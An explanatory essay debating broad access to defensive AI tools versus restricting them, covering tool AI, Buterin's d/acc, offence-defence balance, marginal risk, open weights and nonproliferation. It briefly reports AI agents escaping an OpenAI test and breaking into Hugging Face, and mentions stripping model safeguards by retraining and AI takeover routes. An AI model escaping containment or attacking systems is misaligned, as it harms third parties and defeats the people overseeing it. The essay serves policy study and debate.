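# Broad access to defensive AI tools as a counter to misuse and concentrated power

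## What is being proposed, and what the dispute is about

Supporters of broad access to defensive artificial intelligence (AI) tools want everyone to have them, as protection against people who would use powerful AI to do harm and against a few companies or governments that would use it to dominate everyone else. A tool is defensive if its main use is to prevent, detect or repair harm, even if an attacker could also use it. Examples are software that finds and fixes security flaws, systems that detect disease outbreaks, and methods for checking whether a photograph or a claim is genuine. Opponents argue that many of these tools also help attackers, that nobody can take a tool back once the public has copies, and that developers should therefore restrict the most capable ones.

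### Limiting AI to tools

The dispute is easiest to follow by starting with a related proposal to build only "tool AI", which does bounded tasks under human direction and does not pursue its own goals over long periods. Tool AI would include a program that predicts how a protein folds, but not a system that runs a company unsupervised for a year.

One statement of the case is Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an online essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Aguirre worries about systems that act on their own, work across almost any subject, and also perform at a very high level. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, though he expects those with two to need a lot of managing. For him, human control means that people make the key decisions and that, where a system does act alone, its makers can quantify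 the chance that it will overstep and justify the figure. He thinks humanity would lose little by not building systems with all three properties, because biologists and chemists with good tools can do most of what people hope for from a machine that replaces them, though he concedes that some cures would come later.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more technical version called "Scientist AI." It would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals and no memory from one question to the next. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate passes a threshold.

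Neither design does much to stop the user from misusing the tool. Aguirre gives the example of chemical weapons. Someone who wants them today has to find a team of chemists, pay them, and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable tool that obeys its user, as tools are meant to, removes all of those obstacles. A tool can also be turned into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how to do this with their system by feeding its answers, along with new observations, back in as the next question. They avoid doing so for safety reasons, but they also warn that a dangerous system could arise if hostile actors converted a non-agentic AI into an agent.

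The other danger that survives is concentration of power, a state of affairs in which one or a few actors can impose their will without effective checks. Even if nobody builds superhuman AI, Aguirre writes, the large corporations that own the tools can gain power through them, and so can governments. He does not think the answer is to hand the tools out. He wants restrictions on public release comparable to those on the details of nuclear technology, and he would spread power by other means: publicly owned AI, payment to the people whose data trained the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. He doubts that freely available models would break up concentration, since free operating systems have existed for decades and Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate that market. (Linux, the free system that runs most of the world's servers, is an awkward case for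 him.)

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, responds to the same two dangers with the opposite approach. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence and do not depend on central control. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, presented both ideas in *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios for 2035 by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the "Tool AI" scenario, the world gets many of the promised benefits of human-level AI from powerful, controllable systems with limited agency. In the "d/acc" scenario, progress comes from the bottom up, through decentralised and democratic institutions and a strong emphasis on protective technology. The people Petrini and Erkers consulted included Aguirre for the Tool AI scenario and Buterin for the d/acc scenario.

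The institute offers the scenarios as starting points for criticism and says it neither predicts nor endorses them, so they are not evidence that either future is achievable. They help separate two questions. Tool AI mainly addresses what AI should be able to do, while d/acc mainly addresses who should hold it and for what purpose. A person can accept both, and when Erkers discussed the project on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, the topics included how to combine them.

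### Two claims

The case for broad access contains two claims, which its supporters often make in one breath:

1. Wide access to defensive tools offsets misuse.
2. Wide access to defensive tools prevents monopoly.

Broad access to defensive AI tools could counter misuse without countering concentrated power, or the reverse. Suppose every hospital gets a free program that repairs its software, and extortion by hackers dies out. If one company runs that program on its own servers, every hospital now depends on that company, which has become more powerful. Or suppose thousands of firms and a dozen governments each run their own copy of a strong model. No supplier can dictate terms to them, but criminals also have copies, and people are worse off than before wherever attacking is easier than defending.

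Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the two benefits apart in the same way. They count better cyber defence as a gain from adoption, and count weaker market concentration under a separate heading, the diffusion of power. (The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models and so has a stake in the matter.)

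The claims also support different kinds of release. A company can offset misuse with a service it runs and controls. Users who want to escape dependence on that company need a tool they can run without its permission. This kind of release leaves the company with the least control if the tool turns out to help attackers more than defenders.

### Dual use and the offence-defence balance

A scanner is a program that reads other software and lists the flaws through which an intruder could get in. The same list can help maintainers repair the software and criminals break into it. Specialists call this capability dual use because it serves both protection and attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review with a panel of advisers from over 30 countries, uses flaw-finding tools as an example. It also cites a defensive case from 2025, in which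 Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one.

When both sides can use a tool, which side gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker gains from a given outlay. Suppose a criminal spends $1,000 on running the scanner and turning one flaw into a break-in. If the maintainers can find the flaw, write a repair and get it to their users for $500, then equal means favour the defender, and the field is defence-dominant. If the repair costs $5,000, because somebody has to visit thousands of old machines one at a time, the field is offence-dominant. The same scanner can therefore favour either side, depending on the work required after the scan.

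The offence-defence balance is a concept from the study of war, where scholars used it to judge how likely states were to attack each other. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) apply it to AI in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, and point out that a single system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. If they are right, there is no general answer to whether AI helps attackers, and each field needs its own evidence. They suspect that offence often has a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. For example, making a deepfake needs only accessible tools, while countering its effects is much harder. They infer this advantage from how attack and defence usually work, not from measurements, and their argument leaves open how far cheap automated repair would change the balance.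 They also note that restricting access limits the spread of defensive uses along with unauthorised ones.

### Degrees of access

In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone can obtain without conditions. The important asset is the weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's answers. Four levels are enough to describe this dispute.

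| Degree of access | What the provider can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret: only the developer's staff use the model | All use | Everything | Everything |
| Vetted users: the provider checks who they are first | All use, if the model stays on its servers; very little, if it hands over a copy | The model and its safeguards, on its own servers only | Any account, but not a copy that it has handed over |
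| Hosted service: the public uses the model through the provider's servers | Questions and answers, but not what users then do with them | The model and its safeguards, for everyone at once | Any account, or the whole model |
| Open weights: anyone can download and run the model | Nothing by default | Later versions only, which users may ignore | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Providers have less control over closed models in practice than the table suggests. Some let customers train a hosted model further, which Tse and colleagues note can override its safeguards. Others install closed models on a customer's own premises, often a government's, and *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) gives this as one reason a provider cannot always cut off access by itself. Vetting can fail too, as when the weights of Meta's LLaMA 1 model, intended only for approved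 researchers, leaked in March 2023. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, treat that release as proof that limits on who may hold weights are hard to enforce. Weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

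Developers who release a model's weights lose almost all control over it. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which stops casual users but leaves existing copies in place. Companies that rent out computers for running open models know which ones their customers use, so Kapoor and colleagues think developers could arrange some monitoring with them. Safeguards can often be removed with a few steps of further training. Ordinary users do not need the skill to do this because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. They add that running the largest models takes a great deal of hardware, so for now the worst risk comes from well-resourced attackers. Small defenders such as clinics are no better able to afford that hardware than small-time criminals are.

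A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. This is an argument for releasing models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered broader access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Marginal risk

A release can look alarming yet add almost nothing to what attackers can do, so the standard approach is to assess its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow. Kapoor and colleagues apply this approach to open models, comparing them with closed models and older technology such as web search.

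Suppose a new scanner finds 100 usable flaws in a popular mail program. If attackers can already download a free scanner that finds 90 of them, releasing the new one gives attackers 10 more. If their best tool finds only 5, the release gives them 95. Knowing only that the new scanner finds 100 flaws therefore doesn't help anyone decide whether to release it. The benefit to maintainers also depends on the tools they already have. Those who already find all 100 through a hosted service would learn of no new flaws from an open release, though they may gain privacy or independence.

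A full assessment takes more than one subtraction. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues ask for:

- specify the threat
- work out the existing risk without open models
- work out the existing defences
- show evidence of what the release adds
- judge how hard that addition is to defend against
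- state the uncertainties and assumptions

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. The models in question were from Llama 2's generation, so the finding is little evidence of how dangerous a release would be now. The gap in method remained in 2026, when Tse and colleagues complained that most evaluations still made no systematic comparison with existing tools. They also want evaluators to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model after tampering with it, since such an attacker would not use the model as shipped.

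A known weakness of this measure is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five scanners in a row each find 10 more flaws than the one before, each seems harmless compared with its predecessor, but attackers can eventually find 50 more flaws than they could before the first release. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. It matters more when the baseline moves quickly, and in February 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

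### Three positions

Supporters of broad access, including Buterin, argue that it is safest to give defensive tools to as many people as possible, in forms that no single owner controls. Supporters of restriction, or nonproliferation, argue that only a few people should have the most dangerous capabilities, because a handful of successful attackers could do more damage than many defenders could prevent. A third group wants to give vetted defenders the strongest tools first, through trusted-access programmes, so that they can repair what they can before everyone else has the tools.

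They part on these points:

- whether the defender gains more than the attacker when both have the same tools, in software, in biology, and in the checking of media and claims
- how long a restriction can hold before somebody else builds, copies or steals the same capability
- whether spreading the tools prevents monopoly if the computing power to run them stays with a few owners
- whether citizens can use such tools to protect their privacy and to watch the powerful, or the powerful get more out of them
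- whether the impossibility of recalling a release is by itself a reason not to make one

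## The case for broad access

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress of nearly every kind. A month later, Buterin replied in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that he shared much of the enthusiasm but cared about the direction of progress. He argued that companies seeking profit will not develop protective technology on their own, so people have to choose it deliberately. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he replies to critics and describes the emergency measures he would accept if dangerous AI is close.

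### Mountains and steppes

Buterin's political argument starts with geography. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks it can do so partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The highland peoples of Zomia, in South-East Asia, kept their independence in a similar way. He cites the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite case.

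He thinks easy defence makes decentralisation possible, because people can then live under weak or divided authority without being conquered. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the winner. Better defences also remove some of the reasons for coercion. Governments have less need to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to go after people for spreading a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

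The Swiss example is weak historical evidence. Afghanistan is also mountainous, and Buterin notes that distance from central power can leave room for local strongmen. But his worry about AI doesn't depend on that example. An emperor could never watch every village, and Buterin fears that AI will remove that limit. When he wrote, OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he thinks similar methods could let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control an entire country.

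### Four kinds of defence

He sorts defensive technology into four fields, two for the physical world and two for information. He separates the two information fields by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that a thief who empties a digital wallet is an attacker, but people agree much less about who is spreading misinformation.

- Physical defence is mostly infrastructure that keeps working when long supply chains fail. Buterin expects supply disruption to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
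- Biological defence includes air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, monitoring of wastewater, and open-source vaccines that local facilities could make within a month of an outbreak.
- Cyber defence includes security chips in phones, hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a single fact, such as citizenship, without revealing who they are.
- Information defence includes prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) that shows readers' corrections if users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

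The sequel has a story about the biological part, set in 2042. A new virus appears, and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. About 60% of them put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Because buildings already filter their air, this is enough to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak is over in two months. No government has to order anyone to do anything. (The 60% is Buterin's own figure, chosen for the story.)

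Most of these technologies are easy to support because, like air filters, they are nearly useless to an attacker. Many of them are also not AI. A model that finds security flaws is a much harder case, and the appeal of masks and filters is not evidence for or against it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, expects that separating defensive technologies from offensive ones will be difficult in general. He points out that many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin had conceded in his first essay that some technologies would be both defensive and offensive. He compared defence to freedom, which people still find worth promoting even though its boundaries are also unclear.

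### Leaving out one ingredient

Buterin defends the combination of decentralisation, defence and acceleration by asking what happens if people drop one of them.

Spreading powerful technology widely without favouring defence may prevent any particular group from establishing a dictatorship. But if attacking is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as their protector and staying in charge for good. Trying to slow technology down means losing its benefits and letting whoever cheats get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked so far with nuclear weapons, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

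The remaining possibility is to build defences and let a central authority run them. He objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and cites Covid as an example. He writes that research funded by several major governments may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air, and that compulsory measures caused a lasting political backlash. The origin of Covid remains disputed, and even if the virus came from a laboratory, the lesson for access is mixed, since more laboratories able to do such work would mean more chances of an accident. The example is better evidence that central authorities can be slow to admit mistakes, and that people outside them need the means to check their claims.

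Buterin also ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather have highly advanced AI monopolised by one body with a ten-year head start or delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen cautions that people who follow the co-founder of a cryptocurrency network tend to dislike central control already. Still, support for delay is a surprising result for a programme with "acceleration" in its name, and it led Buterin to wonder whether banning extremely advanced AI and requiring everything else to be open source might be more popular than licensing.

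He doubts that many competing AIs would stay in balance without help. On Ethereum, a program called Prysm once ran more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only after people deliberately worked to reduce it. Superintelligent AIs that improved themselves would be harder to rebalance, because the strongest might pull ahead before anyone could react.

This is one reason Buterin prefers AI tools to autonomous agents. Most image generators take a single instruction and do the rest, whereas he would like programs in which the artist and the AI improve a draft together. People who give feedback at every step have less reason to hand over the planning, so the AI is less likely to do something nobody wanted. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", a newer name for technology in this spirit, which provides safety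 and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

But he sees tools as only a first stage. He expects somebody to build a superintelligence eventually unless a world government polices every small group with a few graphics chips, and he thinks people using tools by hand could not compete with it. His long-term answer is to merge humans with AI through brain-computer interfaces. Many people could support open-source vaccines without wanting to merge with AI.

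### What Buterin concedes

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if AI will match humans in three years and far surpass them in another three, the world has no time to build all these defences, so somebody must also slow down the dangerous work. In the sequel, he therefore asks what rules he would support if the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away.

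He has two complaints about ordinary regulation. First, it is tied too closely to the technology of the day. California's SB-1047 bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and shortly afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. Second, governments usually exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

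He prefers liability, which lets victims sue. Users should bear much of it because they decide what the AI does, but companies that build or run models should bear some too, since many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He would also consider making owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do catastrophic harm, which would give everyone with a server or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it. But this rule could be harsh on small defenders. A clinic might owe damages because of a flaw in software it bought and could not inspect.

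If liability seemed too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years. Manufacturers would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signatories could not shut down one country's data centres and spare another's. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

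Buterin designed the scheme to treat everyone alike, but because the chip needs all three signatures, any one of the signing bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. The pause would also stop defenders from using the same data centres to repair software. He calls both measures stopgaps, because he expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. He would use the time gained to build defences.

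### A security practitioner's version

Buterin argues mainly from the kind of society he wants. Joshua Saxe, a security practitioner, argues from the daily contest between hackers and the people who keep them out. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives several reasons to expect defenders to benefit more from AI:

- There are far more defenders than attackers, and they have far more computing hardware.
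- They control the software under attack and can check it with AI before releasing it.
- They are already losing, so they have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly. A skilled and well-funded team of attackers can get into almost any organisation with the methods it already has.

From this he concludes that companies should offer their best closed models widely, including their cybersecurity capabilities, and watch for abuse. He expects serious attackers to avoid services that monitor and block them. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, though he admits these would give attackers "more capability in the shadows". He accepts this because he fears a worse outcome, in which businesses across the democracies run Chinese models that execute commands on their servers.

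That last argument is about who supplies the models, and it would not persuade people who think the number of attackers matters more than the supplier's nationality. Saxe's point about motivation also leaves out unskilled attackers who could not otherwise break in. They may gain a great deal from a better model, even if a team that can already break in anywhere gains little. As evidence, Saxe says that AI able to write deceptive messages has been available for a few years without transforming crime. This shows that attackers can be slow to use what they have, but it is weak evidence about newer models that can do more of the attack themselves.

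### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also led the work on marginal risk, make a third version of the case. They doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to plan for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they ask governments to concentrate on resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They reject nonproliferation because they think governments could not enforce it, and because a few owners of powerful AI would be single points of failure.

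Narayanan and Kapoor propose some policies that would help however AI develops, including protecting the free press, improving technical expertise in government, building early-warning systems and encouraging software developers to use AI for defence. A second group consists of open model releases, wide availability of AI for defence, and a diverse set of regulators instead of one. They expect this group to help if AI remains a normal technology, but admit that the policies might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these policies cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. A government that changed course on open weights could stop only future releases.

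Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent for broad access is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to other software until something breaks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they point out that fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders adopted these tools, paid for much of their development and used them better than attackers did, because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. The comparison is limited because a person usually has to turn the crash a fuzzer finds into a break-in, whereas an AI model may be able to do both steps.

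Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the change will be painless. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting the most advanced models might help in the short run. They say governments have done so little to build resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which is harder than signing a single order to a handful of AI companies. This explanation counts against their own proposal, since a government that is bad at funding hospital security will probably still be bad at it after a powerful model comes out.

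### The companies' letter

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). NVIDIA's copy from the launch lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), reports 235 signatories by 2 August and reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI had signed, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not.

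The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable capability to detect and respond to threats, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. They also argue that having only a few closed models would weaken competition and leave critical technology with a few providers. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

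They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't say when a restriction would no longer be premature. They also don't explain why a defender who needs a comparable model must be able to download it, when a hosted one might be enough.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Philip Rathle of the database firm Neo4j, who says Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. If he is right, a defender could not count on the owners of the best models when it needed them, which is one possible reason for broad access. One case cannot show how often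 this happens, and vetting such defenders in advance might also have solved the problem.

The letter is a statement of position by interested parties and contains no measurements. Most of it concerns cost, competition and American leadership. Fortune (2026) observed that open models could increase the use of AI worldwide and so help companies like NVIDIA sell more chips.

### Who pays for protection

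Broad access does little good if nobody builds the defensive tools. Safety is often a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they paid, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen says the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world might be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He asks how Buterin would change the market to make protection profitable, which he sees as a fundamental question that Buterin's first essay leaves open.

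Buterin agrees that the problem is real and that d/acc makes it worse, because a business that gives up central control often gives up its usual way of making money. His answer is to fund public goods directly. One method, quadratic funding, uses a sponsor's money to top up small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, or as much of that as the sponsor's pot allows:

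(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a hundred people who give $1 each bring a project up to $10,000, while one person who gives $100 brings it only $100. The formula favors projects with many supporters, and Buterin reports that this turns funding rounds into popularity contests in which obscure software that everyone depends on gets nothing. His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors questions such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models extend those answers to thousands of other comparisons, and the models that best match the jurors' answers determine who gets the money.

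These methods may allocate money well, but they don't raise it. Balvi, the fund behind many of the biological projects Buterin admires, got its money from a windfall in a cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu. Protecting a country's hospitals would need a steadier source, most likely taxes, which would make the programme dependent on the central governments he trusts least.

### If the first harm is final

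Buterin's optimism rests on a pattern: one generation of technology causes a problem and the next one fixes it. London no longer has deadly smog like that of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. In both cases people acted after seeing the damage. They couldn't do that after a disaster that killed everyone, and Buterin himself thinks a hostile superintelligence might cause one.

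Some of his defences can be put in place before the first attack. Clean indoor air slows an airborne virus that no one has identified yet, and a secure operating system can block break-ins that no one has planned. Nielsen's main concern about d/acc is recipes for ruin, his term for technologies that could threaten civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible policy may be never to discover them, and d/acc has no method for preventing their discovery.

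Buterin later applied his case to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI may kill nearly everyone. In a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Abram Demski summarises him as arguing that takeover through biotechnology, hacking or persuasion is "far from a slam dunk". Demski disagrees because he thinks a superintelligence would probably find a better method. If so, defenders could block every method they know of and still lose to a superintelligence, though they would be much safer from human attackers.

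## The case for restricting access

People who want to restrict AI tools rarely want to restrict all of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. It proposes letting dual-use technology spread widely if it favours defenders over attackers, and withholding it only if it favours attackers and could also cause a catastrophe. A program for making deepfakes could therefore favour attackers and still stay on the market. The rule would also leave much of Buterin's programme unrestricted.

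### Germs and old machines

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the second half of the rule to engineered diseases and to attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

They include biology because of speed. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure, and many viruses still have no cure. They also cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and they fear that a similar group could now get the rest from AI. The case is evidence that some groups want to commit mass murder but lack the skill. It doesn't show whether biology favours the attacker, because sarin is a chemical and doesn't spread from person to person.

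Hendrycks and colleagues argue that infrastructure is easier to attack than the Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates. Infrastructure operators often leave known flaws open for years or even decades. Some can't switch the system off to install a repair. Others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business, or need an old version because nothing newer works with their equipment. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the operator missed. For example, someone could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until the surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

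The argument from slow patching holds up even if AI becomes excellent at finding and fixing flaws. A water company that can't install the repairs it already has gains little from a tool that writes more of them. But the argument applies only to machines that nobody can update quickly, and its proponents don't estimate how many of those an attacker could reach.

The rule is also hard to apply to a general AI model, because the same model may belong in both classes. Restriction therefore has to work mostly by controlling who can use the model and for what.

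### Chips, weights and customers

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if smugglers moved them, or stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their permission.

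Buterin's emergency brake also relies on renewed permission, but it would stop every machine or none. The authority in this plan could switch off a single owner's chips, which makes the plan more useful against a terrorist group but also more dangerous if a government wants to punish a critic.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI companies guard model weights against terrorists and against employees who might publish them on principle, but not against the most capable states. Keeping those states out would mean losing a large share of the staff, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They think publication may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a state to make bioweapons. They also propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as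 capable as an expert virologist, since nobody could recall the weights once published.

Companies that host models would train them to refuse dangerous requests, and would relax the safeguards for customers such as virologists who proved who they were and why they needed access. Governments would test the safeguards. Developers would be partly liable if somebody used their model to do great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing because good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

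These advocates of restricted access don't present the restrictions as permanent. They want to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, much as Buterin would use a pause. Both sides want to build defences but disagree about who should hold the dangerous tools in the meantime.

The comparison with uranium has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. The comparison is especially poor for hacking. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) points out that cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and that inspectors can't easily verify them, because a flaw loses its value as a weapon once its owner discloses it. The paper recommends combining nonproliferation with faster investment in defensive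 AI. States have tried to control software before. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that added "intrusion software" to its list in 2013, as the closest precedent.

### When many people can do the damage

The more people could cause a catastrophe, the more attractive restriction looks. A simple calculation illustrates this, though its starting number is invented. Suppose that each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, through malice or by accident. If p is that chance and N is the number of capable people, the chance that at least one of them does it is

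1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 10,000 capable people, the risk is about 1% a year. With a million, it is about 63%.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses this model to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. To guess how many people could exploit some future genetic weapon, Sotos counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found up to 180,000. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of using the weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 16% a year. But the weapon is hypothetical, and someone who can publish papers on genetics can't necessarily build and spread one.

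Sotos later applied the model to AI in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He calculates that with 3,000 such people a civilisation has an even chance of lasting 231 years, and with 30,000, 23 years. He thinks the more urgent danger comes from people using "savants", programs that far exceed humans in one or a few subjects. Many savants would count as tool AI.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

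- **Independence.** Each person decides alone. If capable people work in teams and watch one another, fewer can act on their own and the risk is lower.
- **Equal capability.** Everyone has the same means and the same chance of using them. Sotos shows that a person who is three times as likely to act can simply count as three people. But someone who learns the skill in order to use it may be almost certain to act, and one such person brings the total close to 100%.
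- **No effective defence.** Every attempt succeeds.

Supporters of d/acc attack the assumption that no defence works. If defences stop some of the attempts, the yearly risk changes as follows:

| Capable people | No defence | Defences stop 90% | Defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |

Suppose that 10,000 people are able to carry out an attack, and the risk that one succeeds is 1%. Releasing a tool then raises the number of people to a million. If the release also brings defences that stop 99% of attempts, the risk stays at 1%. If the defences stop only 90%, the risk rises more than ninefold.

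Supporters of restricting access can reply that the best result in the table, 0.01%, comes from building the defences and withholding the dangerous tool. Supporters of broad access then have to show that the defences depend on releasing the tool. This is plausible for software, where huge numbers of people maintain code and need to check it, but much less plausible for clean air, since people can install air filters without a model that designs viruses.

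### Black balls

If a weapon is destructive enough and easy enough to make, a few determined people could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that continued progress will therefore make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals or governing states. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

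Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would have made people curious about the secret, and no government could have collected all the glass. He argues that any large population includes a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would use such a weapon even if they would suffer greatly for it. A weapon could be harder to make and still count as a black ball, for example if five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a germ that killed billions.

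Threats of punishment don't work on the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much, and suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a catastrophe would take. He therefore turns to surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs watch the recordings, and officers step in when someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's output.

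Readers sometimes take Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as a recommendation for mass surveillance. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that criticises the idea, replies that Bostrom says such surveillance would be necessary only if a biological weapon were so powerful that one use could kill billions. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't say whether the surveillance would be worth its dangers.

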